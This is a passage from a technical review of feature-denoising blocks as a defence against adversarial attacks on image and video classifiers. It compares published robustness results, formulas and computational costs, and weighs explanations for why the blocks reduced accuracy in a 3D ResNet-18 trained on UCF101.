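The other parts of the block are essential. Without the 1×1 convolution, accuracy under 100-step attacks fell from 45.5 to 36.8 percent. Under 10-step attacks it fell to 52.1 percent, slightly below the network with no blocks at all. Without the residual connection, the training loss never decreased. Smoothing features is therefore useless or harmful unless the network can combine the smoothed features with the original ones.

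Clean accuracy offers another way to see what the blocks do:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.91% | 62.32% |
| With four denoising blocks | 79.08% | 65.30% |

With ordinary training, the blocks made no meaningful difference. All the variants, including those with ordinary or null blocks, came within about 0.2 points of the plain network. Xie and colleagues see this as support for their explanation, because clean images should produce little feature noise to remove.

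With adversarial training, however, the blocks raised accuracy on clean images by 3.0 points, almost as much as on attacked ones. Removing noise from attacked images does not directly explain this. The blocks also lowered the attack success rate only slightly. Among images that each network classified correctly without an attack, the 10-step attack succeeded on 15.8 percent for the plain network and 14.7 percent for the network with blocks. At 2,000 steps, the rates were 37.1 and 34.8 percent. Much of the benefit may be that the blocks help a network learn from attacked images, which makes it a better classifier with or without an attack.

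### Results against black-box attacks

Xie and colleagues also tested the networks against the five best attacks from a 2017 competition. An image counted as correct only if the network classified all five attacked versions correctly. The budget was ε = 32, twice the budget used in training.

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2017 competition | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 43.1% |
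| With four null blocks | 44.1% |
| With four local filters (mean, median or bilateral) | 43.6–44.4% |
| With four non-local blocks, dot product | 46.2% |
| With four non-local blocks, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| With a non-local block after every residual block | 49.5% |

The 2017 winner was the pixel-cleaning defence from the paper that described error amplification. Two of the five attacks caused most of its failures, and without them its accuracy was 13.4 percent.

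Adversarial training again accounted for most of the robustness. Null blocks added 1.0 point and local filters added about the same, so smoothing a 3 × 3 patch had no clear benefit here. Non-local means added 3.1 to 3.3 points. Placing a denoising block after every residual block raised the gain to 6.4 points, but some of that increase could come from the extra weights, because Xie and colleagues report no network with null blocks in all those places. To make this larger network practical to train, they compared each position with a smaller version of the feature map, which cut the comparisons to a quarter.

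A network of this kind won the defence track of the 2018 competition. It correctly classified 50.6 percent of a secret set of images against all 48 submitted attacks, compared with 40.8 percent for the runner-up. No other team reached 10 percent. The entry used a different backbone, ResNeXt-101. Its advantage didn't carry over to white-box attacks, where it reached 40.4 percent under 100 steps of PGD, less than the ResNet-152 with only four blocks.

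### What happened under untargeted attacks

ImageNet attacks are much harder with random targets than with no target, because an untargeted attacker can choose the easiest wrong class. Most of the 1,000 classes look nothing like a given picture, and getting a terrier classified as a space heater takes a larger change to the image than getting it classified as another breed of terrier.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, compared targeted and untargeted attacks on ResNet-152 networks trained with and without denoising blocks for a budget of 4/255. A random-target attack reached its chosen class on 0.5 percent of images without the blocks and 0.4 percent with them. An untargeted attack with the same budget lowered accuracy from about 69 percent to 39.7 percent without the blocks and 38.9 percent with them. They also attacked the published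 networks from Xie and colleagues at 16/255, and accuracy fell to 6.3 percent without the blocks and 7.5 percent with them.

The table compares matching networks with and without denoising blocks. The CIFAR-10 results come from *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), a paper on automated network design. They include RobNet-large, a network found by automated search.

| Source | Test | Without blocks | With blocks |
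|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | ImageNet, ε = 16, random targets, 2,000 steps | 39.2% | 42.6% |
| Qin and colleagues | ImageNet, ε = 16, untargeted | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Qin and colleagues | ImageNet, ε = 4, untargeted | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| *When NAS Meets Robustness* | CIFAR-10, ε = 8, ResNet-18, 100 steps | 45.10% | 45.82% |
| *When NAS Meets Robustness* | CIFAR-10, ε = 8, RobNet-large, 100 steps | 49.24% | 49.97% |

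Qin and colleagues used only 1,000 test images. Their two differences, 12 images in favour of the denoising blocks and 8 against, are too small to be good evidence of an effect. The CIFAR-10 gains are also small, at about 0.7 points. For RobNet-large, the blocks raised clean accuracy much more, from 78.57 to 84.03 percent. This fits the ImageNet results, where the blocks also helped with clean images.

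Changes to training or to the rest of the architecture achieved more than denoising blocks did. Qin and colleagues proposed a training method that penalises sharp curvature in the loss around each training image. A network trained this way reached 47.0 percent at ε = 4 without denoising blocks, about 8 points more than their network with blocks. The best network from the automated search, also without blocks, reached 52.57 percent on the CIFAR-10 test.

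At ε = 16, where accuracies are very low, Qin and colleagues found that the attacked images seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes. They argue that these changes are no longer imperceptible and that 16/255 may be too large a budget for ImageNet. If so, their results at 4/255, which show no benefit from the denoising blocks, are more informative.

Two other studies attacked the published denoising network but did not compare it with a matching network without denoising blocks. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, compared eight ImageNet models under untargeted white-box attacks and found the denoising network the most robust. They attribute this to its adversarial training. Against attackers who could only query the models, two defences that randomise the input usually did better than the denoising network.

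Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, attacked the network at 4/255 with 50 steps of untargeted PGD and 20 random starting points for each of 1,000 images, which left it with 43.5 percent accuracy. When they chose starting points that gave more varied outputs, using the same amount of computation, accuracy fell to 42.3 percent. This 1.2-point drop, which came only from a better search, is as large as the advantage that Qin and colleagues measured for the blocks at ε = 16.

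### Later work on image networks

A later paper, *An Effective Fusion Method to Enhance the Robustness of CNN* (Ma and Lian, 2022), multiplied the feature map by its smoothed copy instead of adding the two. Some of its CIFAR-10 tests used CIFS, a network that already suppresses channels unrelated to the likely class. After adversarial training with 10 PGD steps, CIFS reached 51.41 percent accuracy under a 20-step attack. A mean-filter module added directly lowered this to 50.97 percent, while the multiplied version reached 51.38 percent. Under a 100-step attack, both versions did slightly better than CIFS alone. The ResNet-18 results compare the two versions but include no network without the module, so they don't show whether smoothing helped.

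None of these tests used AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks that later became a common standard. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack on several newer modules that modify a network's features. They mention the block by Xie and colleagues as an early example but don't test it. The table shows some of their results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. A3 is their own module.

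| Added module | What it does to the features | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CAS | suppresses some channels | 50.02% | 43.40% |
| CIFS | suppresses some channels | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| FSR | separates out non-robust features and repairs them | 51.45% | 45.92% |
| FPCM | adjusts coarse and fine detail separately | 49.92% | 46.14% |
| A3 | scales channels down by different amounts | 58.66% | 47.28% |

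Every module in the table improved accuracy under PGD, but two reduced it under AutoAttack. A3's gain fell from 9.5 points under PGD to 3.0 under AutoAttack. The benefit can also depend on the training method. FPCM is the closest of these modules to a smoothing filter, because its design assumes that adversarial noise is likely to be in fine detail. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.9 points with standard adversarial training but lowered it by 2.4 points with a variant called MART. A gain of about 3 points under PGD, like the one Xie and colleagues found, could therefore shrink or disappear under AutoAttack.

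The modules in this comparison mostly select or rescale channels, and none averages similar positions as non-local means does. Researchers still study smoothing filters as a way to clean the image itself. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) analyses an ideal filter that leaves unperturbed images unchanged and shrinks any deviation from them. According to the paper, no real filter leaves unperturbed images unchanged.

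## How can a denoising block be carried over from images to video?

The denoising block is based on one built for video. In *Non-local Neural Networks*, Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017) turned non-local means into a block that connects distant parts of a clip. Xie and colleagues then adapted that block to clean the features of image networks. Using it on video again means choosing whether to average over space and time together or treat each time step as a separate image.

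### The original space-time block

A convolution combines only neighbouring positions, so a network needs many layers before it can relate a ball in the first frame to the same ball in the last. The non-local block relates them in one step:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, g(x_j), \qquad z_i = x_i + W_z y_i.$$

Here i and j run over all positions in all time steps, f measures how similar two positions are, and g is a learned 1×1×1 convolution, which transforms the features at each position separately. The denoising block has the same form but leaves out g.

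Wang and colleagues tested the block on Kinetics-400, in networks that otherwise combined frames only by pooling. They added five blocks and varied which positions each block could compare:

| Positions compared | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| No blocks | 71.8% | 73.1% |
| Within one time step | 72.9% | 74.4% |
| Across time only | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| Across space and time | 73.8% | 75.1% |

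Adding five blocks to a ResNet-50 that already had some 3D kernels also raised its accuracy, from 73.3 to 74.9 percent. This suggests that the blocks add something 3D convolutions don't provide, which matters for the 3D networks used in robustness research. But these accuracies were measured on clean videos after ordinary training. They show that comparing features across time helps a network recognise actions, but not whether it helps the network resist attacks.

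### The two versions as formulas

Lo and colleagues adapted the image block in two ways. Their 3D version replaces the block's 2D operations with 3D ones, and their frame-by-frame version applies the original 2D operations to each time step separately.

Let $x_{t,p}$ be the features at time step t and place p in the H × W grid. The 3D version of non-local means averages over all T time steps and all places $\mathcal{L}$:

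$$y_{t,p} = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}_{t,p}} \sum_{s=1}^{T} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{L}} f(x_{t,p}, x_{s,q})\, x_{s,q}.$$

The frame-by-frame version drops the sum over time:

$$y_{t,p} = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}_{t,p}} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{L}} f(x_{t,p}, x_{t,q})\, x_{t,q}.$$

The factor $\mathcal{C}_{t,p}$ is defined as in the image block. With dot-product weights, it equals the number of positions, which is THW in the 3D version and HW in the 2D version.

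The local filters extend in the same way. If Ω(p) is the 3 × 3 patch around p, the two mean filters are

$$\text{3D:}\quad y_{t,p} = \frac{1}{27} \sum_{s=t-1}^{t+1} \sum_{q \in \Omega(p)} x_{s,q} \qquad\qquad \text{Frame by frame:}\quad y_{t,p} = \frac{1}{9} \sum_{q \in \Omega(p)} x_{t,q}$$

and the two median filters are

$$\text{3D:}\quad y_{t,p} = \mathrm{median}\{x_{s,q} : |s-t| \le 1,\ q \in \Omega(p)\} \qquad \text{Frame by frame:}\quad y_{t,p} = \mathrm{median}\{x_{t,q} : q \in \Omega(p)\}.$$

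Lo and colleagues tested only non-local means with Gaussian weights, which had worked best on images.

The 3D local filters need care at the ends of a clip, where a neighbouring time step is missing. Networks commonly fill such gaps with zeros. In a feature map with a single time step, 18 of the 27 values in the filter's window would be zeros. The mean would shrink to a third of its correct value, and the median of non-negative features would be zero everywhere. A 3D filter should therefore use only the values that exist.

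If all time steps of a feature map are identical, the two versions of each filter give the same result. In non-local means, for example, each spatial position appears T times in both the weighted sum and the normalising factor, so T cancels out. The versions differ only when features change over time, through movement, noise or an attack.

The name "frame by frame" is slightly misleading in a 3D network, because a time step in a feature map doesn't correspond to one frame. In 3D ResNet-18, the first convolution spans seven frames and the pooling layer after it adds two. The four convolutions of the first stage then add four frames each, since they work at half the original frame rate. A time step can therefore depend on up to 25 frames, more than a 16-frame clip contains. A perturbation of a single frame can reach at least six of the eight time steps before the first denoising block, so denoising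 each time step separately can't confine the damage to one of them.

### Computation and memory

Non-local means compares every position with every other, so the computation it needs depends on the size of the feature map. Hara, Kataoka and Satoh (2017), in *Learning Spatio-Temporal Features with 3D Residual Networks for Action Recognition*, list the layers of 3D ResNet-18. The input is a clip of 16 frames, each 112 × 112 pixels. The first convolution halves the height and width but keeps all 16 time steps. The pooling layer then halves all three dimensions, to 8 × 28 × 28, and each of the last three stages halves them again, rounding up where necessary.

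The table shows how many pairwise weights a denoising block would compute after each stage.

| Stage | Feature map | Positions | 3D version | Frame by frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 8 × 28 × 28 | 6,272 | 39,337,984 | 4,917,248 |
| conv3 | 4 × 14 × 14 | 784 | 614,656 | 153,664 |
| conv4 | 2 × 7 × 7 | 98 | 9,604 | 4,802 |
| conv5 | 1 × 4 × 4 | 16 | 256 | 256 |

The 3D version needs T times as many weights as the frame-by-frame version. After the last stage, T is 1, so the two versions are the same operation.

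The first block accounts for 98 percent of the weights in the 3D version. With 64 channels, each weight takes 64 multiplications to compute and another 64 to apply, so the block needs about 5.0 billion multiplications. The frame-by-frame version needs about 0.6 billion, and all the convolutions in 3D ResNet-18 together need about 8.3 billion. The block's 3D weights take up about 157 megabytes of memory per clip at the usual 32-bit precision.

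Wang and colleagues used two shortcuts that would reduce the computation here. They computed similarities with half the channels, and they compared each position with a spatially pooled version of the map, which reduces the number of pairs to a quarter. For the first block in the table, pooling would leave about 9.8 million pairs.

These figures assume 16 frames, the clip length Hara and colleagues designed the network for. Lo and colleagues don't state the length they used. In a companion study on defending against several types of attack, Lo and Patel sampled 40 frames from each video, and *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same procedure. With 40 frames, the first feature map would be 20 × 28 × 28, and the 3D version would need about 246 million weights. The last feature map would be 3 × 4 × 4, so the two versions would no longer be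 the same there.

Lo and colleagues report that their network has 33.0 million parameters without denoising blocks, 33.7 million with the 3D version and 34.8 million with the frame-by-frame version. Four blocks that compute similarities with half the channels should add 0.70 million parameters, which matches the increase for the 3D version. The frame-by-frame version should add the same number, because a 1×1 convolution has as many weights as a 1×1×1 convolution and reuses them at every time step. Lo and colleagues don't explain the additional 1.1 million. The two networks may differ in more than the range of the averaging, so comparing them isn't a clean test of whether to average over time.

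### Which disturbances averaging can remove

The formulas show what plain averaging does to different kinds of disturbance. Suppose an attack shifts one channel of a feature map by $n_{t,p}$. Any such shift splits into four parts:

$$n_{t,p} = a + b_t + c_p + e_{t,p}.$$

The first part, $a$, is the average shift over the whole clip. The second, $b_t$, is an offset that is constant within a time step but varies between time steps. The third, $c_p$, is a spatial pattern that repeats in every time step. The remainder, $e_{t,p}$, averages to zero over either space or time.

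Averaging within a time step leaves $a + b_t$, and averaging each place over time leaves $a + c_p$. Averaging over both leaves only a. In this small example, a is 1, the offsets are 2 and −2, the pattern is 1 and −1, and there is no remainder:

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Average over space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time step 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Time step 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Average over time | 2 | 0 | 1 |

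The frame-by-frame version therefore can't remove an offset like the one a flickering attack adds, while the 3D version can. However, a flicker that is uniform across the pixels may not stay uniform in the features, because the network sets negative values to zero after most convolutions, and which values are negative depends on the picture. Some of the flicker then varies across the frame, and spatial averaging can reduce that part.

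The same decomposition applies to the real features. A plain average over the whole clip would remove the attack's offsets and patterns, but it would also remove all information about where and when anything happened. Non-local means avoids this by averaging mainly over similar positions, but this also limits which disturbances it can remove. For example, if an attack adds a border to every frame, the border positions may resemble one another more than anything else in the clip. Non-local means would then average them mostly with each other, and the disturbance would remain.

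Averaging over time also blurs moving objects. If a ball occupies a new place in each of eight time steps, averaging each place over all eight reduces the ball's response to an eighth and smears it along the path. The 3D mean filter does this on a smaller scale, blending the ball with whatever was in the same place just before and after. Non-local means can instead match the ball with its appearances elsewhere in the clip. In one clip that Wang and colleagues visualised, their non-local block linked a ball in the first frame to the ball in the last two.

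For a small moving object, the main potential advantage of the 3D version is that it can average across time steps. If a ball fills only one position per time step, the 3D version has seven other views of it to average with, while the frame-by-frame version has none.

The 3D version can do worse when something appears only briefly. In the two-channel clock example from the previous section, matching positions received a weight of about 580. A clean clock position and a clean wall position have a similarity of 0, which gives a weight of 1. Suppose a clock with features (3, 0) appears at one position in one time step, and wall with features (0, 3) fills the rest of the 8 × 28 × 28 map. The frame-by-frame version averages the clock position with 783 wall positions, so the clock contributes 43 percent of its own average and the smoothed digit response falls from 3 to about 1.3. The 3D version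 averages it with 6,271 wall positions, so the clock contributes only 8 percent and the response falls to about 0.25. The residual connection still adds the original features back, and training can sharpen the weights, but a longer clip makes it harder for a brief event to stand out.

### Random noise and optimised perturbations

Averaging works well on random noise because independent errors partly cancel. If each of n values has an independent error with standard deviation σ, their average has an error of only

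$$\sigma / \sqrt{n}.$$

Averaging over the 784 positions in one time step would reduce such noise by a factor of 28, and averaging over all 6,272 positions would reduce it by a factor of 79. Non-local means would reduce the noise less, because it concentrates its weights on similar positions.

An attacker doesn't have to produce independent errors. Suppose the attacker could change every feature by up to η. The largest possible change in a weighted average, with the weights $w_j$ held fixed, is

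$$\max_{|n_j| \le \eta} \Big| \sum_j w_j n_j \Big| = \eta \sum_j |w_j|.$$

With Gaussian weights, which are positive and add up to 1, this maximum is η. The attacker reaches it by pushing all features in the same direction, and averaging more of them doesn't lower the maximum. With dot-product weights, which needn't add up to 1, the maximum can exceed η.

In a white-box attack, PGD computes the gradient through the whole network, including the denoising blocks, so the perturbations it finds tend to survive denoising. The blocks' averaging weights also depend on the features. An attacker can therefore change the features at one position to resemble those of a different object, so that the block averages that position with the wrong part of the clip.

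This calculation assumes a worst case. A real attacker controls pixels rather than features, and the earlier layers may not allow a small pixel change to shift thousands of features in the same direction. Adversarial training can make such a shift even harder to produce. The calculation shows that success against random noise is poor evidence of robustness, but it doesn't prove that the blocks are useless.

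The residual connection further limits the benefit because it passes the disturbance through with the original features. Even if the smoothed copy were perfectly clean and W left it unchanged, adding it would only halve the noise-to-signal ratio.

### Where to place the blocks, and how many

Lo and colleagues followed Xie and colleagues in putting one block after each of the four stages. Wang and colleagues had tried other arrangements but measured only clean accuracy. A single block in any of the first three stages raised their ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.8 percent to between 72.7 and 72.9 percent, but a block in the last stage raised it only to 72.3 percent. They suggest that the last stage's 7 × 7 grid may be too coarse to give precise spatial information. In 3D ResNet-18, the last grid is only 4 × 4.

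There is another reason to doubt the value of a block after the last stage. The network's next step is to average all remaining positions and pass the result to a linear classifier. If the denoising operation were a plain mean over all positions, the classifier would receive

$$\bar{x} + W\bar{x} = (I + W)\bar{x},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average it would have received anyway and I is the identity matrix. A linear classifier could learn the same transformation without the block. Non-local means can still contribute something here, because its weights vary, but the closer they are to equal, the less it adds.

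The first stage offers the most positions to average over, but it also accounts for nearly all the pairwise weights. Leaving out the block at that stage would cut the 3D version from about 40 million weights to 0.6 million. Averaging first over space and then, at each place, over time would keep the block but need only 4.97 million weights at the first stage, about an eighth as many as the full 3D version. The two steps together give exactly the average over the whole clip if the weights are equal, but not if they depend on similarity, because the second step can only compare features at the same place, and a moving object may have left it.

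More blocks helped Wang and colleagues up to a point:

| Blocks | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.8% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 75.1% |
| 10 | 74.3% | 75.1% |

All of these blocks were in the second and third stages. Adding ordinary residual blocks instead didn't improve accuracy, and the ResNet-50 with five non-local blocks beat the plain ResNet-101 although it had only about 70 percent as many parameters, so extra depth alone doesn't explain the improvement. It is unclear whether the same numbers and positions would be best for a defence, since an additional block may also give an attacker more similarity weights to manipulate.

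### Starting from pretrained weights

Because UCF101 is small, researchers often start from a network pretrained on Kinetics. A new denoising block with random weights can interfere with that network because it adds a random mixture of features to the ones the later layers were trained on.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by making each block do nothing at first. They put a batch normalisation layer after $W_z$. Such a layer rescales each channel to a standard range and then multiplies it by a learned scale. They set that scale to zero, which makes the added term zero and leaves

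$$z_i = x_i.$$

The pretrained network therefore gives the same output with the blocks as without them. The blocks can still learn, because the loss changes when the scale moves away from zero. In the first update only the scale changes, since multiplying by zero stops the gradient from reaching the layers before it. Once the scale is nonzero, $W_z$ and the similarity functions start to learn too.

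This also means that the network is initially as easy to attack as before, so any robustness has to come from the adversarial training that follows. The advantage is that this training starts with useful features and can introduce the smoothing gradually.

Xie and colleagues had less need for such a start because they trained their whole network, blocks included, on ImageNet, which has more than a hundred times as many training examples as UCF101. Lo and colleagues report that they trained all their networks end to end, but they don't say how they initialised the blocks or whether the backbone was pretrained. Lo and Patel used pretrained backbones in the companion study. If Lo and colleagues also did so and gave the new blocks random starting weights, part of any loss in accuracy could come from the initialisation rather than from denoising.

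Another option is to copy the trained blocks from a robust image network. To adapt 3 × 3 kernels to video, Wang and colleagues copied each one across t frames and divided its weights by t, so that a motionless clip would give the same result as a single image. The learned layers in a denoising block are all 1 × 1 convolutions, so their weights would fit without this step. However, they would only make sense in a video network whose channels represented the same features as those of the image network. A video network that started from the same image weights would come closest.

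### Video transformers

Self-attention in a video transformer is already very close to a denoising block. It differs from Gaussian non-local means mainly in the learned transformation g, and if g leaves the features unchanged, the result is the 3D version of non-local means. An attention layer that uses all channels together could therefore learn to denoise without any new component. Most transformers split the channels among several parallel attention operations, so they might learn only an approximation.

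Computation would be a smaller obstacle in a video transformer than in a 3D ResNet. With tubelets of 2 × 16 × 16, a non-local block would need only about 154,000 pairwise weights for a 16-frame clip, compared with 39.3 million after the first stage of 3D ResNet-18. Transformers with separate spatial and temporal attention layers already contain counterparts of frame-by-frame denoising and averaging over time.

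Adding a non-local block to a video network that already uses attention would mostly add another attention layer. To find out whether denoising helped, a researcher would have to compare the resulting network with one that had an ordinary extra attention layer, much as Xie and colleagues compared their denoising blocks with ordinary residual blocks.

A mean or median filter would be a more distinct addition, because it always combines neighbouring positions, whereas attention can give them almost no weight. The block would first have to put the tokens back in their original 8 × 7 × 7 grid, leaving out the classification token, which has no position in the video. Each token already represents a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, so even a 3 × 3 filter would mix features from an area 48 pixels wide, almost half the width of the frame, and could easily blur separate objects together.

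## Does feature denoising make video classifiers more robust?

Only one study appears to have directly tested denoising blocks in a video network, and they made the network less robust. Lo and colleagues added the blocks to a 3D ResNet-18 and trained it on attacked videos from UCF101. Under all six of their attacks, the network with blocks classified fewer videos correctly than the same network without them, though the reason is unclear.

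### The direct test

Lo and colleagues closely followed the design that Xie and colleagues used on images, placing one Gaussian non-local block after each of the network's four stages. They tested it against the six five-step, white-box attacks described earlier.

Lo and colleagues trained a separate network for each attack and tested it only against that attack. Every robust accuracy below is therefore a best case, in which the defender knows which attack to expect. The table covers 21 networks, including those in the first row, which they trained and tested on unaltered videos.

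| Training and test data | No blocks | 3D version | Frame-by-frame version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered videos | 76.90% | 70.82% | 69.47% |
| L-infinity PGD | 33.94% | 31.48% | 30.19% |
| L2 PGD | 35.05% | 33.25% | 32.65% |
| MultAV | 47.00% | 42.69% | 41.87% |
| Rectangular occlusion | 41.29% | 37.59% | 38.22% |
| Adversarial framing | 74.81% | 58.87% | 58.74% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 55.99% | 49.14% | 49.14% |
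| Average over the six attacks | 48.01% | 42.17% | 41.80% |

The 3D version lost 5.8 points on average and the frame-by-frame version 6.2. Framing accounts for almost half of the total loss. Without it, the average losses would be 3.8 and 4.2 points.

In the slides from their 2021 conference talk, Lo and colleagues list a different framing figure for the network without blocks, 55.99 percent, which would make both denoising versions better than no block. This is almost certainly a misprint, since 55.99 is also the salt-and-pepper figure in the next column, and the slides' average of 48.01 percent is only correct if the framing figure is 74.81.

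### Which differences exceed the sampling error

A different set of test videos would have given slightly different accuracies. Lo and colleagues don't state how many videos they tested, but all 21 accuracies correspond to whole numbers of videos out of 3,783, the size of the test set in the usual UCF101 split, which Kinfu and Vidal also used. For example, 1,284 correct videos give 33.94 percent.

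For an accuracy p measured on n videos, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{3783}} \approx 0.0077,$$

or about 0.8 percentage points for the PGD results. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 1.1 points if the errors are independent. A difference of more than about 2.2 points, or two standard errors, is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of test videos alone.

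By this standard, the blocks' losses are mostly real:

| Comparison | Above the sampling error | Within it |
|---|---|---|
| 3D version against no blocks | Unaltered videos and five attacks | L2 PGD (1.80 points) |
| Frame-by-frame version against no blocks | Unaltered videos and all six attacks | None |
| 3D version against frame-by-frame version | None | Unaltered videos and all six attacks |

Two of the losses are close to the limit. The 3D version lost 2.46 points under L-infinity PGD, or 2.3 standard errors, and the frame-by-frame version lost 2.40 points under L2 PGD, or 2.2 standard errors. The largest gap between the two versions is 1.35 points, on unaltered videos. Under attack, the 3D version did better in four cases and worse in one, and the two tied under salt-and-pepper noise.

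This calculation treats the test videos as independent, but many UCF101 videos come from the same recording. The full dataset has about 2,500 source recordings, so the test set probably draws on about 700. In the extreme case where a network gets either all or none of the videos from a recording right, the standard errors would be about 2.3 times as large. Only the losses on unaltered videos, under framing and under salt-and-pepper would then still stand out from sampling error.

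The comparison is also more precise because all the networks classified the same test videos, so a set with many easy videos would raise every score together. How much more precise depends on how often two networks disagreed about a video, which the published totals don't show.

### What the clean column measures

In the first row of the table, the undefended network and adversarial training without blocks have the same clean accuracy, 76.90 percent. Lo and colleagues used the same network for both rows of their table, and they trained it only on unaltered videos. Training on attacks normally lowers clean accuracy. In the companion study by Lo and Patel, training on PGD reduced the clean accuracy of a 3D ResNeXt-101 from 89.0 to 78.6 percent.

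The clean column therefore shows that, with ordinary training, the blocks lowered accuracy on unaltered videos by 6.1 points for the 3D version and 7.4 for the frame-by-frame version. It doesn't show how accurately a robust network with denoising blocks classifies those videos. On ImageNet, the blocks clearly improved clean accuracy only after adversarial training, so that missing result could be better or worse than the clean column suggests.

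The column still shows that accuracy fell even without an attack. The blocks may have made the network worse at recognising actions in general, which would also lower its accuracy under attack. To check this, we can assume that accuracy under each attack fell by the same proportion as accuracy on unaltered videos. For the 3D version, that means multiplying each result without blocks by 70.82/76.90, or about 0.92.

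| Attack | 3D version, predicted | 3D version, actual | Frame by frame, predicted | Frame by frame, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity PGD | 31.26% | 31.48% | 30.66% | 30.19% |
| L2 PGD | 32.28% | 33.25% | 31.66% | 32.65% |
| MultAV | 43.28% | 42.69% | 42.46% | 41.87% |
| Rectangular occlusion | 38.03% | 37.59% | 37.30% | 38.22% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 51.56% | 49.14% | 50.58% | 49.14% |
| Adversarial framing | 68.90% | 58.87% | 67.58% | 58.74% |

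For the first four attacks, every prediction is within one point of the actual result. This is only a rough check, because the clean and robust accuracies come from different networks. But it suggests that, for these attacks, the blocks may have made the classifier weaker in general, with no separate loss of robustness.

Framing is the clear exception, with accuracy 9 to 10 points below the prediction. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the blocks make the border harder to ignore. The border is always in the same place, so an ordinary network can learn to ignore it, and the network without blocks scored almost as well under framing as the clean-trained network did on unaltered videos. After the first stage of 3D ResNet-18, about a fifth of the positions in the feature map are too far from the border to be affected by it. The first non-local block then mixes every position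 with all the others in the same time step or the whole clip, including those at the border. In occlusion, the rectangle is placed at random, so even a network without blocks can't learn to ignore a fixed region, which would explain why the blocks did no unusual harm there.

### Competing explanations

Lo and colleagues suggest that conventional image denoising doesn't work well on video, particularly inside a neural network. They conclude that the denoising blocks may degrade the network's features.

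Very similar blocks help video networks in other settings, which is a problem for this explanation. The non-local blocks of Wang and colleagues raised clean accuracy on Kinetics-400, whether they compared positions within a time step or across the whole clip. With longer clips of 128 frames, five blocks still raised the accuracy of a 3D ResNet-50 from 74.9 to 76.5 percent. These blocks differ slightly from denoising blocks, and Wang and colleagues did not test them against attacks, but the results make it unlikely that averaging similar features is inherently incompatible with video networks.

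The results fit several other explanations at least as well.

**The new blocks may have disturbed pretrained weights.** Lo and colleagues don't mention pretraining, but their clean accuracy of 76.90 percent strongly suggests they used it. Hara and colleagues' 3D ResNet-18 reached only 42.4 percent on UCF101 when trained from scratch, compared with 84.4 percent when pretrained on Kinetics.

Adding randomly initialised blocks would have disrupted a pretrained network, and training on UCF101 could have difficulty repairing the disruption. Hara and colleagues got their best results by retraining only the last stage and the final classification layer, whereas Lo and colleagues trained the whole network. In the companion study, Lo and Patel fine-tuned pretrained networks with an initial learning rate of 0.0005, 200 times lower than the rate Hara and colleagues used for training from scratch. Randomly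 initialised blocks might learn too slowly at that rate.

This explanation accounts for the loss in ordinary training and the similar results of the two versions. It also fits the contrast with Wang and colleagues, whose blocks initially left the pretrained network unchanged. One piece of evidence against it is that OUDefend, the block Lo and colleagues designed themselves, was also new to the network but did not reduce clean accuracy. However, they added only one OUDefend block, after the third stage, so it may have disrupted the network less than four blocks would.

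**Network depth alone is a weak explanation for Lo and colleagues' results.** Four denoising blocks may be too many for their 3D ResNet-18, which has only eight residual blocks. Xie and colleagues added four to ResNet-152, which has 50. However, the image results don't suggest that denoising blocks work less well in shallow networks. With ordinary training on ImageNet, Xie and colleagues found that non-local denoising blocks improved ResNet-50 by 0.7 points and ResNet-152 by only 0.17. In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for small images also did slightly better with denoising blocks.

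The feature maps shrink to 4 × 4 positions by the last stage, which leaves non-local means few positions to average over. This could explain why the blocks didn't help, but not why they did harm. Wang and colleagues' block was least useful on the 7 × 7 maps of their network's last stage, but even there it improved clean accuracy by 0.5 points.

**The training set may have been too small.** UCF101 has less than a hundredth as many training examples as ImageNet. A network can learn to match features in ways that work only for the videos it was trained on. Adversarial training may make this worse. As Kinfu and Vidal raised the attack budget during training on UCF101, the gap between training and validation accuracy grew.

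The network's added size is probably not the problem, since the 3D version has only about 2 percent more parameters than the plain network. Non-local blocks can also help on a small dataset. Wang and colleagues found that they raised test-set mean average precision, a score for tasks with several labels per video, from 37.2 to 39.5 percent on Charades, which has only about 8,000 training videos. But these networks had first been trained on Kinetics, so their blocks didn't have to learn everything from Charades.

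Lo and colleagues report only test accuracy, but training accuracy would help distinguish between these possibilities. It would be high despite the poor test results if the network had memorised its training videos, and low if the random blocks had disrupted the network and it had not recovered.

**The averaging may not have caused the drop in clean accuracy.** The video study has no control like the "null" blocks of Xie and colleagues, which do no averaging. If null blocks had also lowered clean accuracy by 6 points, the cause would be adding layers to this network rather than denoising.

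Differences between training runs are another source of uncertainty, because Lo and colleagues report only one result for each network. Xie and colleagues trained the plain ResNet-152 three times on unaltered ImageNet images, and its accuracy varied by only 0.09 points, but the variation could be much larger on a dataset as small as UCF101.

Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If the blocks made no difference, the network without them would have about a one-in-three chance of ranking first of the three networks in any given row of the results. With independent training runs, its chance of ranking first in all seven rows would be $(1/3)^7$, or about 1 in 2,200.

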